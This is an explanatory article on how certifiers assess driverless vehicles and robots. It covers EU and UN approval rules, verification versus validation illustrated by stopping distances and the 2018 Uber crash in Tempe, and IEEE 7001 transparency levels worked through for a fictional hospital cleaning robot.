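# Transparency for the safety certification of autonomous systems

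## What certification is and what transparency means to a certifier

In safety certification, a body that did not build a machine decides whether it may go into service. The certifier is either that body or the assessor who examines the system on its behalf. An autonomous system, such as a driverless car or a robot that cleans hospital wards, can make decisions itself in response to inputs, with more or less human intervention. A certifier can learn a good deal about brakes or a boiler from measurements. With an autonomous system, much of the danger lies in the software's decisions, so the certifier also needs honest information about why the system behaves as it does, which transparency is meant to provide.

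*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as the process in which an independent body determines that a system complies with the applicable regulations. The paper adds that this assessment is legal, not scientific. A certificate means that someone with authority was satisfied, on the available evidence, that the system met a stated set of rules, but it does not prove that nothing will go wrong.

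### A shuttle and the people who judge it

Suppose a company in the European Union has built a driverless shuttle to carry passengers between a railway station and a hospital. Before selling it, the company needs type approval, which is official permission to sell a vehicle type. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) sets out each party's role in the approval process.

The maker is responsible for every aspect of the approval, and for ensuring that each vehicle off the production line matches the approved type. This holds even where other firms did much of the design, so a shuttle company that buys its driving software from a supplier still answers for that software. The approval authority is a national body that issues, refuses and withdraws certificates. It also designates technical services, the laboratories and assessment bodies that carry out tests and inspections. Once the authority has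 certified the type, the maker itself issues a certificate of conformity for each shuttle it produces. (All this presupposes a vehicle with a design speed above 25 km/h. A slower shuttle falls outside the law's definition of a motor vehicle.)

A more specific law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), governs the driving software. It covers fully automated vehicles in three uses: transport within a predefined area, transport along a predefined route with fixed end points, and automated valet parking. The shuttle falls under the second use. Its maker must file a documentation package, meaning the descriptions, analyses and test results that a maker submits or makes available to the certifier. The package must describe the operational design domain, the conditions (roads, weather, time of day and so on) for which the maker designed the system,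 and include the maker's statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. The authority or its technical service then assesses the system.

Member states keep the right to regulate where vehicles like the shuttle circulate and how local transport services run them, so a successful application does not guarantee that the shuttle can operate on the street outside the hospital. The EU rules are also still changing. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) describes an amendment, in force since 24 March 2026, that removed the limits on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking.

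By the time the technical service checks the shuttle, the maker's engineers will have tested it for years. They know it better than anyone, but they want it sold. The hospital that will pay for the shuttle service may also send people, but they will ask whether the shuttle suits their site, and they will see only what the contract entitles them to see. An independent body can offer independent assurance, which is justified confidence in safety, reached by people who did not build the system and do not gain from its approval. Because the assessor is an outsider, it starts out knowing less about the shuttle than the maker or the hospital, and it depends on the maker for the information it lacks.

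Some countries don't require an outside review before a vehicle is sold. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles comply with the federal safety standards, and the test procedures in those standards apply to the compliance testing done by NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency (NHTSA, 2020). Under self-certification, an outsider may not see the evidence until the vehicles are already carrying passengers. A manufacturer whose design cannot meet all the standards can apply for an exemption to sell or commercially deploy the vehicle anyway, and in 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on interim guidance for such exemptions.

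In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that grant type approvals and recognise each other's. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a page from the vehicle-security software vendor AUTOCRYPT, explains that the companion global technical regulation is for countries to write into their own law, whether they use self-certification or national approval. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object.

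The requirements in these texts matter more to a certifier than their legal route. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely more on a safety management system, in-service monitoring and a safety case than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The safety management system is the maker's organised, auditable set of processes for keeping a product safe over its life. In-service monitoring is the collection and reporting of safety data after approval. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. An assessor can run a pass/fail braking test without seeing inside the system, but has to see the evidence behind a safety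 case to assess it. The move away from fixed tests therefore makes access to the system's internals much more important than it used to be.

### How the shuttle decides

*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual design of such a vehicle as a loop of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. When a child steps out from behind a parked van, for example, cameras, radar and laser scanners deliver raw measurements. The interpreting software groups these into objects, labels one of them a pedestrian and predicts where she will be a moment later. A planner compares the options (brake, steer round her, carry on) and picks one. The control software turns the choice into brake pressure and steering angle, and the loop starts again. The European Commission distinguishes tactical functions such as lane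 choice and overtaking, which work over seconds, from operational ones such as braking for an emerging hazard, which work over milliseconds.

An error at one stage of the loop affects the stages after it. If the interpreting software labels the child a plastic bag, the planner may choose an action that would be sensible for a plastic bag. An assessor who sees only that the shuttle failed to brake cannot tell whether the fault lay in the sensors, the labelling, the planner or the brakes, and each would need a different repair.

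When a person has written the software as rules, the assessor can find the line that deals with a red light, read its condition, trace it back to a requirement and write a test for it. The interpreting part, however, is usually a neural network, a learned component whose behaviour comes from training data rather than written rules. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the result through a simple function to the next units. The weights are set by a training procedure, not an engineer. The procedure adjusts them over a great many labelled pictures until the outputs match the labels often enough. There may be millions of weights, and typically no single one stands for "child". The assessor can read every weight and still not know how the network will respond to a child in a yellow raincoat at dusk.

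*IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper by members of a group working on a transparency standard at the engineers' association IEEE, raises but does not answer the question of whether something counts as transparent if people can inspect all its parts but not understand the behaviour that emerges from them. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of expert workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) warn that systems with learned functions may acquire unsafe behaviour or become excessively complex. They call the ability to trace the root cause of a failure critical.

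Some developers have gone further and use "end-to-end" systems, in which learned components handle the whole path from sensor data to driving decisions. These systems lack even a boundary between interpreting and planning for the assessor to examine. In late 2026 Japan summarised the views of governments and industry on these systems for the UN talks, in a document that GlobalAutoRegs lists. The respondents broadly agreed that end-to-end systems fall under the framework of Regulation No. 185 and should not be a special case, and that explainability and root-cause analysis are important. The talks have not yet resolved how a maker is to supply either for such a system.

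### What transparency means, and to whom

*IEEE P7001* cites a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in which 73 included transparency, more than any other principle. The term has no agreed definition, so *IEEE P7001* provides one that an assessor could apply. In this definition, transparency means that a stakeholder receives information from the system or from the people who designed it, and that this information is honest and relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour. The information must also be given at a level of abstraction and in a form that are meaningful to the recipient.

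The definition includes the designers, so a record of why an engineer chose one sensor over another counts as much as a data log from the vehicle. It also requires the information to be in a form that suits the recipient, so a maker who hands over a file of ten million weights has, on a fair reading, provided very little transparency. In this usage, explainability is the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts.

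IEEE published the finished standard as IEEE 7001-2021, which defines graded levels of transparency for each of five audiences. The right-hand column below lists what each audience needs in the case of the shuttle.

| Audience | Why they need the information | What it could be for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Users | To predict the system and trust it to the right degree | A plain answer to "why did we stop?" |
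| The wider public and bystanders | To share space with the system and debate its regulation | A clear sign that the vehicle drives itself, and notice that its cameras record |
| Certifiers | To judge whether the system is safe and fit for purpose | The technical specification and the record of the maker's checks; for more demanding levels, source code and the make-up and origin of the training data |
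| Accident investigators | To find out how and why something went wrong | A recorder that stores events and, ideally, the reasons for high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | To advise a court, an inquiry or an insurer | The investigators' findings, and evidence of how the maker manages quality |

Meeting one of these needs does not necessarily meet the others. A passenger wants to know about a sudden stop, an investigator wants to reconstruct a particular incident, and a court wants to know who is responsible. All three are asking about something that has already happened. The certifier has to assess future journeys by every vehicle of the type, across the whole operational design domain. A screen that explains the shuttle's actions to passengers is of little help with that. A crash recorder is also of little help before a crash, although the certifier should check that the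 shuttle has one.

The certifier shares one need with the investigator, which is to learn why something happened as well as what happened. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* notes that driverless cars carried only simple event recorders, from which investigators could learn what had gone wrong but not why. An example from Fisher and colleagues is easily adapted to the shuttle. Suppose that on a test run it does 45 km/h in a 30 km/h street. The speed log would look the same whether the shuttle's map held the wrong limit or its planner sped up to get clear of a lorry that was about to hit it. If the map was wrong, the fault will recur wherever the map has such an error, and the remedy is better map data and a check against the road signs. If the planner was avoiding the lorry, the software did what its designers intended, and the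 certifier has to ask whether the law permits it. Fisher and colleagues note that German law did not at the time they wrote, even in life-threatening situations.

### Seeing the machine and seeing the work

Even if the maker can explain the speeding and every other decision the assessor picks out, the assessor needs more. Porter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of transparency. *Machine transparency* is visibility of what goes on inside the system, including explanations of its output. *Assurance transparency*, the kind still missing here, is visibility of the human decisions around the system over its life: why the engineers used a particular learning technique or dataset, what they changed and when, and what use they intended.

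The running example is an imaginary robo-taxi service. A taxi provides machine transparency when it alerts a remote operator that the weather is degrading its sensors and that it will make an emergency stop unless the signal improves or a human takes over. Assurance transparency covers the design history, such as the decision to add or alter certain training data. An auditor would need that history if the whole fleet kept failing to yield control properly to human operators in certain places and the auditor wanted to know whether a bias in the data contributed. The two kinds overlap when training data is altered, because the altered dataset is part of machine transparency and the decision to alter it, with the reasons, is part of assurance transparency.

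A certifier who has only machine transparency or only assurance transparency can go badly wrong. With machine transparency alone, the assessor of the shuttle could replay any braking decision and see which object the software had detected, but would not know how the maker chose the scenes for replay, how many earlier versions had failed them, or whether anyone had considered pedestrians in raincoats. An assessor with only assurance transparency would have a file of plans, reviews and results, but could not check whether the software behaves as it does for the reasons given there. For example, if every pedestrian in the maker's tests stood on a zebra crossing, the network could in effect be responding to the stripes and still produce excellent test results.

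EU law requires some information about both the system's design and how the maker checked it. The European Commission's list of what the maker must file includes an outline of the software architecture and how the maker determined the system's logic. It also includes the maker's approach to checking the system, the choice of test scenarios, and the methods and tools. The list doesn't settle how detailed these descriptions must be, and a block diagram can satisfy an item on it without being much use.

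Porter and colleagues point out that seeing information is not the same as understanding it, and that too much of it can draw attention away from what a developer would rather hide, so it doesn't follow that the maker should hand over everything. They borrow a standard from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, which is that information should be true, relevant, sufficient and clearly expressed. They concede that nobody has yet established how to determine the right amount. This is a practical difficulty for a certifier, because only the maker knows which ten pages of a ten-thousand-page file matter.

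### The order of the work

The certifier should decide what it wants to know before it opens the file. For the shuttle, it first asks what the vehicle must do on the route between station and hospital, what could hurt someone there, and what would count as safe enough. These questions determine whether it needs documents alone or also source code, training data and time with the engineers. The certifier and the maker should agree on this access early, because a maker that kept no record of its training data cannot produce one later.

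The assessor then inspects the design and the maker's records against the questions. Next, the assessor runs tests to confirm the maker's results and to probe weak spots found during the inspection. The tests must check both whether the shuttle behaves as its specification says and whether that specification suits the real route. The certifier judges the safety case as a whole only after these steps, and then grants approval, refuses it or attaches conditions.

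The certifier's work continues after the certificate is issued. Topcu and colleagues stress that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, and contexts change, as when the hospital opens a new entrance or the maker sends out a software update. The UN rules therefore require makers to monitor and report on performance after deployment, and to fit vehicles with a data storage system for safety-relevant data, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). If those data contradict the safety case, the certifier has to ask its questions again.

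## The difference between verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specified system is fit for its intended use in its real setting. *IEEE P7001* summarises these as two questions: "is this system right?" for verification and "is this the right system?" for validation. An assessor can verify the shuttle by comparing a test result with the maker's specification, and validate it by comparing the result with the conditions it must handle on the road between the station and the hospital. The shuttle can pass one check and fail the other, and the maker has to disclose different parts of its files for each.

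### From Boehm to the current standards

The two questions come from software engineering. Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, wrote about them in *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979) and again, while at TRW, in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives his version: in verification, an engineer asks "am I building the product right?", and in validation, "am I building the right product?" Both titles refer to requirements and designs rather than finished programs. Boehm wanted engineers to find problems early, while they are still fairly easy to handle, and engineers can find a mistaken requirement before anyone writes code.

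Engineers have since applied both terms to whole systems. Snoderly and Faisandier's *System Verification*, an article in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), defines verification as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled". For validation, SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)* uses the definition from the quality standard ISO 9000, which calls for objective evidence that the system meets the requirements of "a specific intended use or application". The current standard on system life cycles, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), has a separate process for each. IEEE's (2024) standard on verification and validation also distinguishes conforming to the requirements of a development activity from satisfying the intended use and the users' needs.

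The life-cycle standard defines a requirement as a statement that "translates or expresses a need", and the translation can be wrong. Someone at the shuttle company turned a need (don't hit a patient who steps off the kerb) into a number (stop within 30 metres). Verification checks the shuttle against that number, so it can't detect that the number is wrong. Only validation, which checks the shuttle against the original need, will find the mistake.

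Snoderly and Faisandier note that a comparison in verification generally gives a yes or a no, while validation may need a value judgement about whether the result is acceptable. Verification can confirm that 27 metres is less than 30, but the maker, the hospital and the certifier could reasonably disagree about whether 30 metres is short enough outside a hospital. The certifier therefore needs the maker's reasoning as well as the figure.

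Verification and validation can both start before the vehicle is finished. A diagram from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, shows both checks applied to the requirements, then the design, then the built system. In *System Validation*, Faisandier and Adcock list waiting until the end of a project to validate as a common mistake.

### Loose usage

Regulators often say "validation" when they mean testing in general. UN News described the global rules of June 2026 as containing "a shared method for validating vehicles". The summary of the companion technical regulation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) uses "multi-pillar validation" to mean tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The European Union rules for driverless vehicles call the maker's test evidence, including results from simulation tools, "validation results". Many of those tests will compare the vehicle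 with its specification, which makes them verification in the sense used here.

Engineers are not much more consistent. *A Framework for Test and Analysis*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Bergamo, quotes a well-known scheme for grading software companies in which validation determines whether software "satisfies specified requirements", which is almost word for word how other standards define verification. Slides from Harvey Mudd College state that the terminology is not standardised, and use "verification" only for formal techniques. In *Validation*, a conference talk about the term losing its separate meaning, Armstrong (2011) offered two plainer questions: did you test what you were supposed to test, and did you test the right things?

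Blurring verification and validation can hide an assumption. Fisher and colleagues call software reliable to the extent that it consistently meets its requirements, "namely that it makes good decisions in all situations". Meeting the requirements is the same as making good decisions in all situations only if the requirements cover all situations, and the requirements for an autonomous system on a public road never quite do.

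An assessor who receives a "validation report" should therefore ignore the title and check what the maker compared each result with. Faisandier and Adcock say that verification and validation use the same techniques, so the technique doesn't show which one was done. A braking test on a track is verification if the engineer compares the stopping distance with the specification, and validation if she compares it with the stopping distance needed on the hospital road.

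### A shuttle that stops in time, on a dry road

Suppose the specification says that the shuttle, travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), must stop within 30 m on a road where it can brake at 5 m/s². The stopping distance has two parts: the distance the shuttle covers before the brakes act, and the distance it covers while braking. For a speed *v*, a delay *t* and a deceleration *a*, the total is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

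With a delay of 0.3 s, the shuttle travels 15 × 0.3 = 4.5 m before the brakes act and 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 m while braking. It stops in 27 m, with 3 m to spare, and passes verification.

When it rains, the shuttle can brake at only 3 m/s² on the wet surface. It still travels 4.5 m during the delay, but braking now takes 15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 m, so it needs 42 m to stop. At the 30 m mark, where it should have stopped according to the specification, it is still moving at about 30 km/h. Validation fails because the specification was wrong for the place of use, even though no part has failed.

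More dry tests or a closer inspection of the brakes would not reveal this. The maker has to change the specification. It could limit the shuttle to 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) in the wet, which brings the distance just under 30 m. It could also exclude wet roads from the operational design domain, but then the hospital shuttle could not run when it rains and might not be worth buying.

The 30 m figure needs validating too. If a bend near the hospital gate hides people until they are 25 m away, a shuttle that needs 27 m to stop cannot stop in time, even on a dry road. If the specification had not mentioned the road surface, the maker could have used the dry test to claim a pass while the assessor used the wet test to claim a failure. Faisandier and Adcock observe that ambiguous requirements can cause uncertainty about compliance. They also warn that a result that complies in one environment may not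 comply in another, and they would treat no result as definitive until the complete system operates in its real surroundings.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software was still under development, and Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing such cars, so the crash was not a failure of certification. But the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's recorded data, and its account describes the system's inner workings in the kind of detail a certifier would want beforehand.

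The timeline below comes from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), with speeds converted from miles per hour.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | How the software classified the woman | Where it expected her to go, and what followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle | No prediction; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
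| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Vehicle and other, switching several times | Stationary or along the left lane, switching |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering round her is no longer possible, and the software holds back the brakes |
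| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's path; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | No new classification | The operator takes the steering wheel |

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the changing labels so badly disrupted the software's predictions of movement. The software predicted each object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a lane. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. Each time it relabelled the woman, who had been walking steadily across the road, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement.

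Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The software could still predict their paths from their observed speed, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified the woman as one.

The delay before braking was also part of the design. Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert the operator when the second began. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms causing violent manoeuvres. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the crash after that second,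 the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard just to reduce the impact.

The operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked back at the road about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors.

### What each check could have caught

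Much of the system's behaviour in the fatal crash followed its design. It suppressed braking from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact, so it would have passed a verification test of the one-second rule. It would also have passed a test of the rule against braking hard when braking could not prevent the collision. The system reported no sensor or software failure during the trip.

The misclassification was the failure that verification was most likely to catch. The software had a class for pedestrians and failed to use it for 5.6 seconds. If the specification required the software to recognise people on foot anywhere along the route, a staged test at night with someone pushing a bicycle could have shown that it didn't, and the log would have shown the labels switching. But tests might still have missed the failure. NTSB connects the misclassification with the design's lack of provision for people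 crossing away from a crosswalk, and engineers who based their tests strictly on that design might have put every test pedestrian on a crosswalk.

Only validation could have caught the missing provision itself, because a verifier has nothing to check if the specification leaves out such pedestrians. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and their training covered jaywalkers. The company already knew about the hazard and had prepared its operators for it, but had left it out of the software. Someone needed to compare what the operators knew with what the design provided for.

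The one-second delay depended on an assumption about the operator, and checking that assumption is also part of validation. The NTSB estimated that an attentive person would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash. But it also found that research consistently shows people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely looked at the videos from the camera facing the operator. A validator would have asked whether a real person, alone on her 74th run of the same loop, would respond as the design required.

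The braking limits are a subtler case, because an engineer could verify each one separately and find nothing wrong with either. With braking allowed to increase by at most 5 m/s³, it took 1.4 seconds to build up from zero to the permitted maximum of 7 m/s². The software recognised the emergency with 1.2 seconds left, so even without the delay, the car would have reached the woman before it was braking at that maximum.

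Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. A hazard analysis of the whole car should have identified the loss of this safeguard, but testing Uber's software against its own specification probably would not have, because the braking system was outside that software.

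Uber changed the design after the crash. The new software allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and no longer held back the brakes. When Uber ran the recorded sensor data through it, the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. This is good verification evidence that the revised design handles this one case, but an assessor can't tell from it which other kinds of behaviour the design still leaves out.

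### When data stands in for the specification

In Tempe, a careful reader of the design could have found the gap, because engineers had decided which objects received a goal. A learned component may have no such rule. Nobody can write a complete specification of "pedestrian" that covers people on crutches, a child in a costume and a man carrying a mattress, so the maker partly replaces the specification with labelled pictures. The training pictures determine what the network will treat as a pedestrian, and the test pictures determine whether the maker accepts the result.

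The substitute can fail without anyone noticing. If a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 20 of whom are pushing bicycles, a network that misses only those 20 scores 99.8 per cent. It would pass a requirement of 99.5 per cent despite missing every pedestrian pushing a bicycle. If the test set contained nobody with a bicycle, the same network would score 100 per cent. Makers often draw the training and test pictures from the same collection, so whatever is missing from one is likely to be missing from the other.

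This gap is a verification problem because the specification requires the network to detect pedestrians, including a woman with a bicycle, and it doesn't detect her. It is also a validation problem because the pictures are in effect the detailed specification, and they don't match what is on the street. The danger is that the verification and validation teams each assume the other has dealt with the problem.

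A maker can separate verification from validation again, at least partly, by writing a specification for the data that lists the kinds of people, clothing, light and weather the pictures must include, with a minimum number of each. Snoderly and Faisandier say that engineers can verify any engineering element for which they have a reference, and there is no reason to exempt a dataset. The assessor of the shuttle can then verify the data by counting, for example to check that it contains the 500 wheelchair users the list requires. To validate the list, the assessor can watch who crosses the road at the hospital entrance. If patients cross with drip stands and the list doesn't mention them, the list is wrong. No list will be complete, but an outsider can read one and notice what is missing, which is very hard to do with a million unlabelled pictures or a file of weights.

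### What the maker has to disclose

Faisandier and Adcock compare verification to looking into a glass box and validation to using a black box, where only the inputs and effects matter. A maker could take this to mean that validation needs no access to the system's internals. Tempe suggests otherwise. A black-box test would have exposed the missing provision only if someone had thought of sending a test pedestrian across the road away from a crosswalk. An assessor who read how the software assigned goals would have come across the gap without having to think of it first. (Mathematical proof, which can support verification, has the same blind spot: it shows that a design satisfies a stated property, not that anyone stated the right one.)

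For verification, the maker mostly has to provide material that its engineers should already have. The least familiar item is traceability, a record that links each requirement to the parts of the design and code that implement it and to the tests that check it. Snoderly and Faisandier describe a matrix that lists the element, the technique, the expected result and the actual result for every check. An assessor can search it for requirements without tests.

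The material for validation is harder to collect. Some of it consists of assumptions that seemed too obvious to write down, such as a dry road or an alert operator. Some of it is known to people outside the engineering department, such as test drivers or hospital porters. The maker has to gather this material and record it in a form that an outsider can dispute.

| Check | What the maker discloses | What the assessor of the shuttle can do with it |
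|---|---|---|
| Verification | Specification | Establish the exact claim: from 15 m/s, within 30 m, braking at 5 m/s² |
| Verification | Traceability | Find requirements that no test covers, and code that serves no requirement |
| Verification | Code | Confirm that it implements the design, and that the tested version is the one in the vehicle |
| Verification | Test results, with the expected values and the means to repeat the tests | Recalculate the 27 m and run the test again |
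| Verification and validation | Make-up and origin of the training and test data | Count the wheelchair users, and ask whether the pictures come from places like the hospital road |
| Validation | Assumptions | Ask why 5 m/s², why 30 m, and what happens if a supervisor isn't watching |
| Validation | Intended users | Check that the design allows for patients, visitors and the staff who oversee the shuttle |
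| Validation | Operating conditions | Compare them with the rain, the darkness and the bend on the actual route |
| Validation | Hazard analysis | Look for missing dangers, such as people who cross away from the crossing, and for dangers that the maker considered and dismissed |

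## Setting how much the certifier must be able to see

Few products justify giving the certifier every file that verification and validation could use. Getting the source code of a floor-cleaning robot may take months and add very little, but a block diagram is not enough to certify a 54 km/h shuttle. IEEE 7001-2021, which grades transparency for five audiences, lets the maker and the certifier agree in advance on a numbered level of transparency. The PDF is free through the IEEE GET programme (IEEE, 2022). The standard is voluntary and gives no one a right of access, so a certifier has to get that right from the approval rules or a contract.

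Under the general principle in IEEE's description of the standard's scope, it should always be possible to understand why and how a system behaved as it did. This includes good behaviour, because a system can be right for the wrong reason, like the network that responds to the stripes of a zebra crossing. The standard covers training data and the engineering process as well as the finished machine. It sets out requirements and ways to demonstrate that a system meets them, but gives no advice on how to build transparency into a design.

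### The scale from 0 to 5

The scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most that is achievable), with a separate score for each audience. According to *IEEE P7001*, the 2021 paper on the draft, the working group had to choose between describing existing systems and challenging designers to do more, and it did some of both. Level 1 is what a well-designed system would already have or could easily add. The higher levels go beyond normal practice, and some depended on research that was still under way.

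The paper gives the investigators' levels for robots in abbreviated form but only outlines the certifiers' levels. The certifiers' column below combines that outline with the paper's two worked examples.

| Level | Certifiers | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Documents showing how the maker verified and validated the system, including at least a technical specification | A recorder that can play back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
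| 2 | Descriptions of the system and of how the maker validated it | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | The same, plus a high-level model (a simulation) of the system | The same log in an open or industry-standard format, plus high-level decisions |
| 4 and 5 | Source code and everything needed to repeat the verification and validation; for systems that learn, the make-up and origin of the training data. The paper calls these "higher levels" without numbering them | At 4, the reasons for the high-level decisions; at 5, tools for visualising the log |

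A contract that specifies a level should use the wording of the standard itself, because the paper distinguishes only slightly between levels 1 and 2 for certifiers, and the finished text may differ from the draft. For example, the draft left level 5 for users undefined, whereas the IEEE Standards Association describes the finished standard as having five levels for every audience.

For most audiences the levels are cumulative, so a system at level 3 also meets levels 1 and 2. The levels for users are an exception, because a designer may replace the written manual of level 1 with the interactive simulation of level 2. The scores for different audiences are independent, so a shuttle with an excellent crash recorder could still score 0 for certifiers.

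### Specifying transparency before the design

The standard has separate processes for planned and existing systems. The process for planned systems produces a System Transparency Specification, which sets the required level of transparency for each audience. *IEEE P7001* illustrates this process with nextVac, a fictional maker of household robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals, clinics and care homes.

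The company starts by visiting healthcare sites and talking to staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. It then writes the transparency specification before producing an initial product design. Next, it assesses the design's ethical risks using BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. If the assessment finds a problem, the company repeats the process until it has a product that is feasible, suits the customers and deals with the risks.

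This is slightly circular, because the paper also says the risk assessment should guide the choice of levels. The first levels must therefore be provisional, and a certifier who agrees to a level early should keep the right to raise it.

Robohub's *RoboTed a case study in ethical risk assessment* quotes the BS 8611 definition of ethical harm, which is broader than injury and includes anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. A certifier also needs a conventional hazard analysis covering collisions, falls and fires. The method has at least one real application close to nextVac's case. In *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, McGinn, Scott and colleagues combined BS 8611 with another planning tool, the ethics canvas.

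The outline specification for nextVac comes out as follows:

- **Users: levels 1 and 2.** They get a full manual and an interactive visual guide. The company rejects levels 3 and 4, at which the robot would answer "why did you do that?" and "what would you do if...?", because it has only a few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds.
- **The public: levels 1 and 2.** The robot is visibly a machine, shows where its sensors are, and comes with public information about the data it stores.
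- **Certifiers: level 3.** They get descriptions of the robot and its validation, plus a simulation. The company also undertakes to have the robot certified against relevant safety standards.
- **Accident investigators: level 3.** The robot logs its high-level decisions. The company rejects levels 4 and 5 because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.
- **Lawyers and expert witnesses: level 4.** The company keeps complete audit trails for its quality management, ethical risk assessment and ethical governance.

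These choices become design requirements. An engineer who knows from the start that the robot must log its decisions can plan for logging, which is much harder to add to a finished product.

### The certifier's part in full

The paper recommends asking for an explicit reason why a higher level is unnecessary. nextVac gives a reason for users and investigators, but not for certifiers. The specification below supplies the missing reason, using invented figures for the robot.

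| Entry | What nextVac writes |
|---|---|
| System and use | Cleans hospital corridors by day, among patients. Weighs 60 kg with a full tank and travels at up to 0.8 m/s. Follows written rules, with no learned component |
| Level | 3 |
| Documents | Technical specification, description of the control software, hazard analysis, and the complete validation record, including failed tests |
| Model | A simulation that the certifier runs without nextVac's help, choosing the corridor width, the grip of the floor and the movements of people |
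| Acceptance test | In 20 situations of the certifier's choosing, the model and the real robot make the same decisions, and their stopping distances agree to within 10 per cent |
| Why level 2 is too low | Documents cover only the situations nextVac thought of, and no hospital will clear a corridor for weeks of trials |
| Why the next level is unnecessary | The certifier can trigger every behaviour in the model and on the robot. A bumper switch cuts the motor power without going through the software |
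| What reopens the choice | A learned component, a higher speed, a new function such as an ultraviolet lamp, or a failed acceptance test |

The stopping-distance formula used earlier for the shuttle shows what the model adds. Suppose the robot takes 0.25 s to react and brakes at 1 m/s² on a dry floor. From 0.8 m/s, it travels 0.2 m before braking and 0.32 m while braking, so it stops in 0.52 m. But this robot wets the floor as it works, and if that halves the braking, it needs 0.84 m to stop. If a patient steps out of a side room 0.7 m ahead, the robot stops in time on the dry floor but hits her at nearly 0.4 m/s on the wet one, which could knock over someone frail.

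A validation report might give only the figure for dry floors. A certifier with the model can lower the floor grip, see the collision, and check whether a lower speed limit on wet floors prevents it. Source code would help little, because it may do exactly what its author intended.

Level 3 may not be enough, though, because the model is the maker's own simplified version of the robot and can be right where the code is wrong. A timer that overflows after 30 days of continuous running would probably not appear in the model or in 20 short trials. The bumper limits what such a fault can do, so the certifier must inspect the bumper's wiring before accepting the argument. But opening the source code could weaken security, because secrecy is often a first line of defence, as *IEEE P7001* notes. A sensible compromise would be for nextVac to open only the code of the stopping function. The single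 score for certifiers can't show that compromise, but the two parties can write it into the specification.

### How severity sets the demand

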